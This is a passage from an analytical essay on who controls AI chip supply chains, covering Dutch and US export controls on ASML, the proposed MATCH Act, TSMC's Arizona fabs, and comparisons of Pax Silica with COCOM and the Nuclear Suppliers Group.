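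In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its own licensing to the same range, 1.50 to 2.4 nanometres. The United States then stopped applying its rule to those Dutch exports. The Dutch government regained the authority to license all of these machines, but it did so by adopting the threshold the United States had chosen.

### How much leverage ASML gave the Dutch

Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both governments about these negotiations for a post that previews a longer paper. Dylan chose ASML because it is what political scientists call a "most likely" case, one where a theory has the best chance of being right. ASML has no rival in EUV and only one, Nikon, in DUV immersion, and copying its machines would take many years and tens of billions of dollars. If controlling ASML doesn't let a middling power influence a great one, controlling a weaker chokepoint probably won't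 either.

Dylan asked the officials whether the Netherlands would have imposed the DUV controls on the same timeline without American pressure, and their answers suggested it would not have. The Dutch worried mainly about relying on Chinese imports. Restricting exports was expensive for them because ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

The United States could have applied the foreign direct product rule to ASML from the start, and one official described the rule as a "pistol on the table". Dylan asked why it waited, and no former American official named the risk of Dutch retaliation. Most of the answers were about alliances, which the Biden administration had promised to repair, and it preferred to persuade its partners. Some officials also worried that foreign companies would "design out" American parts, which would leave Washington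 with less control later.

The interviews also contain evidence that the Dutch had influence. The American controls of October 2022 addressed a Dutch complaint that American deposition and etching tools were helping Chinese factories compensate for the lack of EUV machines. The controls hurt American companies first, Lam Research most of all. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, publicly called them a "down payment" to show that the United States would share the cost. The Dutch also got months of delay and a great many sales. Even the zero threshold helped the Dutch government, which could tell Beijing that the Americans had forced it to act.

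Dylan gives less weight to this evidence, arguing that the United States would not have imposed the October 2022 controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, that the two governments had agreed the implementation timeline in advance, and that the licences for extra shipments disappeared soon after Washington learned of them. The last point is convincing, but the other two are weaker. A government can adopt a policy both because it is useful and because it will please an ally, and the Dutch may have bargained for a slow timetable.

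Former officials are also not fully reliable about what they feared. An American who helped run the negotiations may prefer to remember restraint as a choice. They might not have thought about retaliation because they never pushed the Dutch hard enough to make it likely. Still, none of them cited fear of retaliation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ASML made Washington cautious.

Dylan explains the result with a concept from Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy. She distinguished pressing another state to do something from *structural power*, the power "to decide how things shall be done". A state with structural power over production influences what companies make, who makes it and on what terms. American companies design most of the leading chips and much of the software used to design others, and American parts are used throughout the machines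 that make chips. The Dutch make their decisions about ASML within a supply chain that Washington can disrupt at many points.

Dylan concludes that a middle power needs a chokepoint that the leading power cannot easily replace. Cutting off access to it must also hurt the leading power more than the middle power, and the middle power must be able to survive retaliation for at least a while, including in unrelated areas such as finance or defence. The Netherlands clearly has such a chokepoint, but it seems to fail the other two requirements, because stopping EUV deliveries would badly damage ASML and the United States could retaliate in almost any area.

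The same conditions suggest that Taiwan has leverage over the United States but is also vulnerable to it. TSMC may be even harder for the United States to replace than ASML, and losing its chips would do enormous damage to the American economy. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and the prospect of American help against China. Japan and South Korea host American troops. For all three, American retaliation that weakened their security could be much worse than the loss of chip sales.

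The study covers a dispute over sales to China in which the Dutch stood to lose only some revenue, and this limit favours the dispersal side. If an American government tried to use advanced AI to dominate its allies, they would have far more to lose by giving in, and might credibly make a threat that was unthinkable over DUV machines. Nobody can test this in advance, but the interviews suggest that American officials in 2022 and 2023 were not used to treating such a threat as a constraint.

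### The MATCH Act

The Biden administration could choose not to use its strongest powers against allies. In 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed to remove much of that choice. They introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House on 2 April and in the Senate on 13 April.

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) applies to any "allied supplier country", meaning a country that makes the relevant equipment and is not China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or another designated state. American agencies would have 60 days to list the equipment and the factories of concern. They would immediately start asking allied governments to adopt matching controls, including a ban on servicing machines already installed in the listed factories. The list would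 have to include every DUV immersion machine, whatever its precision.

After 150 days, the agencies would have to certify to Congress that all the allies had adopted controls with "the same practical effect" as the American ones, or name those that had not. They would have to impose American controls directly on exports from any country they named. The bill lets them do this by claiming jurisdiction over the finished machines, by restricting the American parts inside them, or both. To define which goods the United States could cover, the bill combines a zero de minimis threshold with the broad version of the foreign direct product rule.

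The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only for allies already taking verifiable steps towards rules at least as strict as the American ones. If an ally complied, the agencies could lift the American controls on its exports. If it later weakened its own rules, they would have to restore the American controls within 60 days of determining that it had done so. The Netherlands could therefore write its own law and run its own licensing office, but its exports would still face controls at least as strict as the American ones.

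A House committee softened the text before approving it on 22 April. Its version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies 240 days, replaces outright refusal of licences with a presumption of refusal, and allows licensed servicing. It is more intrusive in one respect, because American agencies would look for weakening in an ally's "licensing administration policies or practices" as well as in its written law. The version that congressional leaders discussed in December reportedly returns to 150 days but keeps the softer treatment of servicing.

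Supporters of the bill fairly complain that a joint control may do little if one seller ignores it. If American companies stop selling a machine and Dutch or Japanese companies carry on, China still gets the machine and the Americans lose the sale. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, the bill's stated purpose is to close such gaps, which put American producers at a disadvantage. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export official, had told the Senate in 2023 that the deal with the Dutch and Japanese left their companies free to sell items and services that American competitors could not.

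The Dutch government nevertheless rejected the bill. Its main objection was that each country should set its own export rules, as Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). He also pointed out that the United States was still allowing some advanced AI chips to go to China while demanding tighter controls from its allies.

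China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects that share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's managers argue that more restrictions would push Chinese firms to develop rival machines sooner. The argument is self-interested but plausible.

Sjoerdsma said he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed, he said, his government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would work with the EU to limit the damage, possibly through countermeasures. This account is from Reuters, as cited in Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies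 "must be agreed, not imposed".

Involving the EU makes the threat more serious, because the Netherlands would struggle to withstand a trade conflict with the United States on its own and the EU is one of the largest markets in the world. Since 2023 the EU has also had an Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets it respond to economic pressure with tariffs or with limits on investment and public contracts. But the Dutch would then need the support of other European governments, some of which may care more about American military protection than about ASML's Chinese customers.

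The bill would also affect the Japanese companies Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Japan's actions in 2023 suggest a less open way to keep some independence. It adopted export controls soon after the United States asked, but according to a Reuters report from that July, it did not intend to presume that every application should be denied. Japanese officials could keep approving sales case by case while appearing to be in line with Washington. The MATCH Act would remove this option because it compares the practical effect of the rules.

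Congressional negotiators attached the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it and two other chip measures. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One of the other measures would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would partly answer Sjoerdsma's charge of double standards.

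The outcome was still open on 8 December, and Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the bill too broad and thought it might be delayed until the new year if Congress could not amend it in time. He still expected enough support for further limits on China's access to chip technology, so a delay would not necessarily protect ASML's sales.

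The lobbying suggests that the United States at least partly decides which machines a Dutch company may sell to China. The Dutch parliament wrote to the US Congress, and a Dutch minister flew to Washington, to influence that decision. The Dutch also face pressure from China, whose government issued regulations in April 2026 that allow it to retaliate against foreign laws with extraterritorial effects. A Dutch company that obeys the American rules may therefore have to worry about Beijing's response.

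### American permits for Korean factories

South Korea's experience is less dramatic, but its dependence on the United States is at least as direct. Samsung owns a memory-chip factory in Xi'an, China, and SK hynix owns factories in Wuxi and Dalian. These factories need a steady supply of American tools and spare parts. The American controls of October 2022 would have cut off that supply, so Washington gave both companies a one-year authorization. In October 2023 it replaced this with open-ended "validated end-user" status, which let them import most equipment without separate licences.

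The Commerce Department announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. In December it approved annual licences for 2026 instead. The factories kept running, but the companies now needed new American approval each year. The change did not require South Korea's consent, although its government and companies lobbied over the terms.

The MATCH Act as introduced exempts existing factories in China whose owners are based outside the countries of concern. This would protect the Korean plants from the bill's new restrictions. It also shows how an ally can benefit from bargaining with Washington without having the power to overrule it.

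American rules also cover high-bandwidth memory, the component that gives South Korea most of its power over AI. Under the controls of December 2024, memory of this kind made in South Korea can fall under American law when it goes to China. The companies may then need Washington's permission even if Seoul approves the sale.

### The move of chipmaking to Arizona

The United States cannot make advanced AI chips without its partners, which has so far given it a strong reason to treat them with some care. Much of that dependence is on Taiwan, and it may weaken as TSMC builds factories in Arizona.

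TSMC's first Arizona fab began volume production in late 2024, using a 4-nanometre process, and the company plans to start 3-nanometre production in a second fab in 2027. It said in 2022 that the two fabs together would make more than 600,000 wafers a year. That would be less than 4 per cent of TSMC's total 2024 capacity of about 17 million wafers, although the total includes many older and simpler chips.

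In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, enough for six fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the following month that Arizona would eventually have about 30 per cent of the company's capacity for chips at 2 nanometres and below. Most of the rest would stay in Taiwan.

In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal under which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that he wanted to bring 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, answered that moving so much was impossible. Taiwan's government can slow the process, because TSMC needs its approval for large foreign investments. But Taiwan also needs access to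 the American market, and the tariff deal shows how Washington can use that need to get Taiwanese companies to build factories in the United States.

When a chip factory is in Arizona, the United States has legal power over its production, even if the owner is Taiwanese. Taiwan cannot use export controls to stop wafers that never leave the United States. The American president also has a stronger power than export licensing, since the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies in the country put government orders first.

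Thirty per cent of TSMC's best capacity would not make the United States self-sufficient in normal times, because American companies currently buy far more than that. It might be enough in a crisis, when a government trying to keep its lead in AI could reserve the output for its own laboratories and military and accept shortages elsewhere in the economy. If each supplier has a 0.3 probability of going along with an abusive plan, as in the earlier example, the plan would be about three times as likely to succeed once it no longer needed Taiwan's cooperation.

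Other stages of production are also moving to the United States. Intel makes advanced chips in Arizona, Samsung is building a fab in Texas, and SK hynix plans to package high-bandwidth memory in Indiana. EUV lithography is the important exception, because new American fabs would still need machines made in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, with mirrors and lasers from the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf. The Netherlands and Germany could therefore keep their leverage longer than Taiwan, and might become the only allies that could stop the expansion of American chipmaking by refusing to supply it. Even if they refused, the machines already installed would keep working as long as the Americans could get parts and maintenance.

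### Refusing, delaying and bargaining

An ally's independence depends heavily on whether it wants to approve or refuse a sale. Every supplier state can be stricter than the United States. If the Dutch government refused to let ASML sell a machine to a Chinese, Indian or Brazilian buyer, no American export rule would require ASML to deliver it. American diplomats might object, but the refusal would remain legally valid.

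An ally that wants to be more lenient has much less freedom. In the DUV dispute, the Netherlands obtained about a year of continued sales after the January 2023 deal and some influence over the order in which governments acted, but it could not maintain a different policy for long. An outside state therefore has poor odds of finding a supplier state that will sell when Washington refuses, at least for goods the United States cares about as much as it cares about chips for China.

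Even the delay depended on American officials who valued alliances and had the discretion to wait. The MATCH Act would limit their successors to a deadline with one short extension. There would still be bargaining over the wording of the rules, exemptions and how servicing is treated, as there already has been in Congress. But the Dutch would be negotiating only how to comply, unless they could persuade the EU to make enforcement costly for the United States.

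The critics' second premise is therefore largely right about permission to sell, but less secure about the allies' power to withhold supply. The allies keep the legal authority to withhold it, but American officials have not seemed to fear that they will, and the Arizona factories may give those officials less reason to. The dispersal side's best hope is probably a joint refusal by several allies, since the United States could retaliate against one of them far more easily than against all of them at once.

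## Whether supplier states act as one body, and how much of it is public

Several governments can adopt the same policy without deciding as one body. Suppose five neighbouring countries ban a pesticide. Each may have read the same research and acted on its own, which is *parallel policy*. Four may have copied the fifth because their farmers depend on selling there, which is *following a leader*. Or all five may belong to a commission that votes on pesticides, and members enforce the ban even if they voted against it. Only this last case is *joint authority*, in which states share a procedure and each treats its results as settled.

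A farmer who wants the pesticide can't buy it under any of these arrangements, but they differ in how the policy can be changed. A government with a parallel policy can change it alone, and followers can change theirs if the leader changes first. Under joint authority, even the most powerful member has to go through the procedure. A practical test for joint authority is therefore to look for decisions that went against a member, preferably the strongest, and check whether it complied.

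The critics' third premise is that the supplier states act as one body, largely out of public view. Two older supplier groups, one for Cold War technology and one for nuclear equipment, are benchmarks for Pax Silica, the American-led group that now covers AI chips.

### COCOM, 1949 to 1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) kept weapons and advanced technology from the Soviet bloc and China. The United States and its European allies set it up in 1949. It eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Three of today's supplier states (the United States, the Netherlands and Japan) belonged to it.

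COCOM had no treaty. Its delegates met in an annex of the American embassy in Paris and maintained three lists of controlled goods, covering weapons, nuclear items and industrial technology with military uses. Each government enforced the lists through its own licensing law.

Decisions required unanimity, so a government could protect its exports by refusing to list an item. But once an item was listed, any other member could stop that government from selling it to a forbidden destination as an exception. Even occasional objections could block many requests. If each of the 16 other members independently objected to 2 per cent of requests, only about 72 per cent (0.98¹⁶) would succeed.

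Members approved most requests for exceptions during the 1970s, and late in that decade the United States made more of them than any other member. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States announced that it would no longer agree to exceptions for significant sales to the Soviet Union. This became every member's policy for most of the following decade. It was full joint authority, because governments that would have allowed a sale turned down their own companies when the committee did not approve it.

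COCOM's procedure had limits, and the two clearest cases support different conclusions. During the Korean War, COCOM adopted stricter controls for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain later wanted to end the difference but failed to get the Americans to agree. In 1957 it dropped the extra restrictions anyway, and most of the other members followed.

In 1982 the United States went outside the committee. President Reagan wanted to stop a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to western Europe, but the allies would not agree to a joint embargo on the equipment. His administration then applied American export law to European companies that used American technology, much as the foreign direct product rule does today. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour their contracts, West Germany and Italy also resisted, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. The episode is the best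 precedent for the kind of joint refusal by allies that might protect the Netherlands now. The refusal worked when four large European economies resisted together over a project they all wanted.

Enforcement depended on the members' own police and courts, though the United States could also punish violators. Between 1981 and 1984, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers, and hid what they were exporting. The Japanese and Norwegian governments acted when the sales came to light in 1987, but the US Congress still imposed its own penalties the next year, including a three-year ban on imports from the two companies.

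COCOM's members kept its discussions and votes confidential, and some governments preferred not to mention the committee at all. A foreign buyer could read the national control lists, which followed the common ones closely, but could not find out which member had blocked a purchase. The members dissolved the committee in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which took over much of its work in 1996, has no veto over individual sales.

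### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The following year seven supplier governments began to meet privately in London to agree on conditions for future sales. They were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The group now has 48 member governments, including China, Brazil, South Africa and Kazakhstan.

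Under the group's guidelines, a member should sell reactors, fuel and related equipment only if the buyer promises not to use them for explosives, guards them, and gets permission before passing them on. International inspectors must be able to check. Since 1992, a buyer without recognized nuclear-weapon status has also had to accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities, including any it built itself. Members change the guidelines by consensus and apply them through national law, again without a treaty. When a member refuses to sell goods that have both civilian and nuclear uses, it tells the others, who should consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This makes it harder for the buyer to get the goods from another member.

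Developing countries have long complained that the group is a cartel. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promises its members the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment for peaceful nuclear energy, but the suppliers later added conditions in meetings that most buyers did not attend. The complaint is mostly that the sellers agree on some terms of sale without the buyers, which is true. But the group does not act like an economic cartel, which limits sales to raise prices, because Russian, French, American and South Korean companies compete hard to sell reactors.

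The best evidence of the group's authority is an exemption it granted to India. In 2005 President George W. Bush promised India civilian nuclear trade, although India had never joined the treaty and did not accept inspection of all its facilities. Congress made the trade conditional on consensus approval by the suppliers' group, which then had 45 members. At a first meeting in August 2008, several governments objected and proposed dozens of amendments. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to hold out at a second meeting in September. American officials lobbied the holdouts heavily, India publicly reaffirmed its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests, and the holdouts gave way on 6 September.

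The strongest member got its way here, but the other members have a real say. The United States spent three years on the matter and needed the consent of New Zealand, which exports no reactors. It has since failed to get India admitted to the group, because China has opposed that since 2016.

Members have also broken the guidelines, or at least stretched them. In 2001 Russia shipped fuel to India's Tarapur reactors over the objections of nearly all the other members, saying the reactors needed it for safety. China built additional reactors in Pakistan and said they were covered by an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004. Both governments defended their sales as permitted exceptions, which suggests they took the rules seriously enough to feel they had to justify themselves.

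The early London meetings were secret, and suspicion of them contributed to the complaint that the group was a cartel. Since 1978 the International Atomic Energy Agency has circulated the guidelines publicly, and the group's chair holds talks with non-members. Discussions among members remain confidential.

### What Pax Silica has agreed

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, or "silicon peace", in December 2025. The Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute's analysis, *Pax Silica*, places the name in a line from the Pax Romana to the Pax Americana. Each of those was a peace kept by one dominant power, so the name doesn't suit a partnership of equals.

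Seven governments signed Pax Silica's founding declaration on 12 December 2025: the United States, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology policy institute, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Many of the newcomers, including Argentina, Chile, Kazakhstan, Panama and Germany, signed around a summit in Washington in June. The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, signed on 24 June, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026).

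Taiwan has not signed Pax Silica, despite its lead in making the most advanced chips. American officials were describing it as a "guest contributor", alongside Canada, the EU and the OECD, according to Chen, Wu and Gorin's TaiwanPlus report on the launch, *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026*. Taiwan attended the June summit as a non-signatory, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026). Most governments do not formally recognize Taiwan as a state, which may explain its status. Canada is also still an observer, and Estonia became one in June, according to *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026), from Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Pax Silica's members include Paraguay but not Taiwan, so they cannot decide on their own who gets AI chips.

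The founding declaration is short and general. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) reproduces it in full. The signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on everything from minerals and energy to chips and leading AI models. They intend to reduce "excessive dependencies", deal with dumping and other unfair trade practices, and give "trusted partners" access to AI technology. On export controls, they recognize the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies". They may take "complementary actions as appropriate".

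Those phrases describe parallel national policies with some coordination. The declaration contains no common control list, voting rule or way to settle disagreements, and it does not define who counts as a trusted partner or who decides. It is also non-binding, as Ng (2025) reported for the Straits Times in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*. That alone would not rule out joint authority, since COCOM had no treaty either, but COCOM's members had agreed on a way to make decisions, which Pax Silica's members have not done.

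The group has gone further on AI policy than on exports, but in a direction that may surprise people who hope to make AI safer by controlling chips. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the State Department published a separate declaration in which nearly three dozen countries commit to growth-oriented AI policies over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said at the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He also called the initiative "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS. The initiative shows no sign of becoming a safety authority, and if a supplier club is to govern dangerous AI,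 it will have to reverse the main thing its members have so far agreed about AI policy.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

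Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports the State Department's account of the declaration. The signatories adopt a common framework for identifying "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials and know-how whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile government a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital systems that coordinate trade. The governments commit to working together to protect both and to enforcing their national policies more strongly. They propose five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

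The State Department said that the declaration turns shared principles into "a working partnership with a common baseline". The declaration is closer to joint authority than the founding text, because a common way of identifying sensitive technologies could develop into a common control list, and COCOM began with such lists. However, the working groups are only proposals, and the signatories still promise to enforce only their own controls.

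The United States, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the declaration. The Netherlands, Taiwan and Germany did not, so it covers neither ASML's home government nor TSMC's. The Netherlands and Germany had joined Pax Silica only in June and may not have been invited to what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat".

The dispute over the MATCH Act comes closest to testing what membership in Pax Silica means. Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* noted that the Dutch joined despite their disagreements with Washington over trade with China. Sjoerdsma took his complaint about the bill to Congress and the EU. Pax Silica had no procedure for hearing it, and neither government acted as if it did. COCOM, by contrast, existed to decide disputes such as whether a member could sell a machine to China.

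The United States also coordinates most of Pax Silica's practical work. It convenes the meetings, announces new members and finances the first projects. These include a system in Panama called Pax Pass, which would check high-value cargo and speed up trusted shipments, and an industrial zone in the Philippines. Philippine officials said in May that the United States had asked for American law to apply in the zone and that they had refused. Helberg denied having sought diplomatic immunity for Americans there and said he wanted legal certainty for investors. The two governments argued about this without involving the other members.

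| | COCOM | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at its largest | 48 | 25 signatories by August 2026; Taiwan and Canada only take part as guests or observers |
| Decision rule | Unanimity, including for exceptions to the embargo | Consensus | None in the founding declaration |
| What the public can see | National control lists, but not votes | Guidelines, but not discussions | Declarations and lists of signatories |
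| A decision against the strongest member | Allies refused to embargo pipeline equipment in 1982 | China has kept India out since 2016 | None so far |

The supplier states are not one body by the standard of joint authority. They share information and objectives and often adopt similar controls, but mostly the United States leads and the others follow. Critics can still base their case on American pressure, for which there is much better evidence, but their complaint is then mainly against the United States and only weakly against Japan or the Netherlands.

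Pax Silica is less than a year old, and COCOM also took time to develop. Pax Silica's members would be much closer to acting as one body if they adopted a common control list, agreed not to approve sales that a partner had refused, or gave each other a veto over exceptions. Pax Pass could have the same effect less obviously if the members jointly decided which companies count as trusted shippers. For now, customs decisions remain subject to national law, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out.

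### Secret decisions

The word "hidden" in the critics' conclusion can mean either secret or undeclared. A decision is *secret* if the people it affects cannot find out what was decided or why. An authority is *undeclared* if nobody openly claims it, even when every decision is public. For example, three landlords who own all the housing in a town could publish their identical leases and still never admit to setting the town's housing policy.

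There is good evidence of secrecy in how the suppliers reach agreements. On 12 December 2022 the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported a deal to limit exports of chip technology to China. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked the government in writing how the deal would affect Dutch and European security, whether ministers had discussed it with their colleagues in Brussels, and whether the limits were proportionate. In a reply that the Tweede Kamer published, the minister said that changes of policy were "not at issue at this time" and referred members to a letter of 1 December and a confidential technical briefing held on 8 December.

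The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached their understanding on chipmaking tools the following month and never published it. The Dutch cabinet publicly announced new controls to parliament on 8 March 2023, in a letter printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). The letter presented the controls as national measures that the cabinet had judged necessary. Parliament could then debate the measures, but it could not compare them with what the government had promised Washington.

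Decisions on individual licences are even harder to see. Helberg has confirmed that the State Department takes part in reviewing every licence for advanced chips, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. American law keeps the applications confidential unless officials decide releasing them is in the national interest. The Commerce Department can also impose a new licence requirement by private letter to a company. Nvidia learned from such a letter in August 2022 that it needed licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, and the public found out because Nvidia had to tell its investors. In May 2025 the department sent similar letters to the main suppliers of chip design software. It withdrew the requirement about five weeks later, during trade negotiations with China, without having published a rule.

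The Netherlands publishes more about its licences, but the concentration of the industry limits what it discloses. In January 2025 the Dutch government told parliament that it would leave most of ASML's sales to China out of its public figures on exports with military uses. When a product has only one exporter, publishing statistics about it comes close to publishing that company's accounts. The government therefore has a reason to say little about how it uses the power that this concentration gives it.

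### Rules made without the usual checks

American export rules are public once they take effect, but the government can make them with few of the usual checks. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and defend the final version in court if somebody sues. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from most of these requirements. In October 2022, the Commerce Department issued its broad chip controls as final rules, some effective the same day, and asked for comments afterwards.

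There is a reasonable argument for not publishing draft controls, since a draft gives every target of the rule a chance to stock up, as Chinese chipmakers did before the Dutch controls took full effect. But Japan published its proposed controls on chipmaking equipment at the end of March 2023, took comments for about a month and put the rules into effect in July. Consultation made the controls somewhat less effective, because China was importing Japanese equipment heavily that summer, but it apparently didn't defeat their purpose.

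The limits on judicial review are harder to justify, because a court case that follows a decision gives nobody advance warning of it. In 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji Esquel, a textile company in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, on its Entity List of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American goods. The department cited forced labour. The company denied the accusation and sued. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing. Because Congress had excluded ordinary review, the company could win only by showing that the department had clearly exceeded its legal powers, and the judges thought that unlikely. They did not have to decide whether the accusation was true.

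A listed company can instead ask a committee of officials from several departments to remove it from the list. The committee adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list. These rules are published, but the deliberations are not. A company whose request is denied has no further appeal within the department.

Dutch courts have been more willing to intervene. A Dutch government report on export licences mentions several lawsuits in 2024 over exports of strategic goods to Israel. In the best known case, three Dutch organizations sued over parts for F-35 fighter aircraft, and an appeal court ordered the state to stop supplying the parts. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that the government itself had to reassess the licence. The case shows that a court in a supplier state can hear a complaint on behalf of people abroad,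 although it did not involve chips. A challenge to a refusal to sell would probably be harder to win, since no rule of international law gives foreigners a right to buy Dutch machines.

### Open rules and undeclared power

Much of the system is public, and it faces more scrutiny than COCOM ever did. Anyone can look up the overlay, in nanometres, at which an ASML machine needs a Dutch licence, or the performance at which an Nvidia chip needs an American one. The Dutch parliament has repeatedly questioned ministers about ASML and can remove them. In the US, the MATCH Act and the committee's changes to it are public, and the final vote on the defence bill that may contain it will be on record. The negotiations over what to put in that bill are mostly private, but foreign governments knew enough about them to lobby.

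This openness mostly helps people inside the supplier states. A Kenyan official can read the American control list as easily as an American can, but cannot vote in congressional elections. Some oversight is not public. A 2025 law requires the Commerce Department to report each year to congressional committees on licence applications involving listed companies in China and certain other countries.

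Money for Pax Silica is also hard to trace, even for Americans. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent. The public listing for the Panama cargo system showed total funding of zero while officials were promising up to $50 million. This looks more like ordinary administrative confusion than concealment, but it makes the initiative harder to judge from outside.

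As for undeclared authority, American officials have been open about what they want. Helberg told a congressional committee that the defining question was who would control "the industrial foundations that make AI possible" and who would have to depend on them, according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. A government trying to hide its ambitions would be unlikely to say this in public testimony. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle". The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, and the group is not especially small, since it has admitted India, Kazakhstan and Argentina. Still, the accusation shows that the project is not secret.

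Nobody has declared a responsibility towards the states outside. Helberg talks about control of an industry and the security of his partners, and the San Francisco signatories promise to protect "the prosperity and independence of our peoples". None of them claims to be governing AI for the rest of the world, so none has offered to explain its decisions to outsiders or hear their objections. The critics have a stronger case on this point than when they suggest a concealed plan.

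Suppose a university in Nairobi orders a large number of advanced chips and the American government refuses the licence. Before refusing, the Commerce Department notifies the exporter and gives it a chance to respond. The university is not a party to the application and has no right to see the reasons. It could ask its own government to raise the matter, but Pax Silica has no office that handles such complaints, and officials in Seoul or The Hague could truthfully say they had not made the decision.

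## The difference between refusing to sell and making rules for others

The critics' fourth premise is that the supplier states use export law to make rules for people in other countries. Declining to sell is only a decision about a government's own trade, but a government that makes rules for foreigners has to explain why they should obey them.

### What counts as legislating

To *legislate* for others is to issue them general rules covering a wide range of conduct, back those rules with sanctions and claim a right to obedience. Sanctions alone are not enough, as the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A gunman who orders a bank clerk to hand over money can make the clerk comply, but the clerk has no duty to do so. Legislators, unlike the gunman, claim that people have a duty to obey them.

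The range of conduct that the rules cover also matters. The international chess federation issues general rules, punishes players who break them and thinks players ought to comply, but people don't call it a legislature, because its rules cover only chess.

The fourth premise requires rule-making, but the rules can be narrow. Calling the suppliers an "AI legislature" is a stronger charge because it requires broad rules.

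### The seller who refuses

Sweden decides which countries may buy its Gripen fighter jets. A country that Sweden turns down keeps its laws, its territory and the aircraft it already has, and is no worse off than if Sweden had never built a jet. Refusing to sell is not a way of governing other countries, because otherwise Sweden and every other country with an arms export law would govern much of the world.

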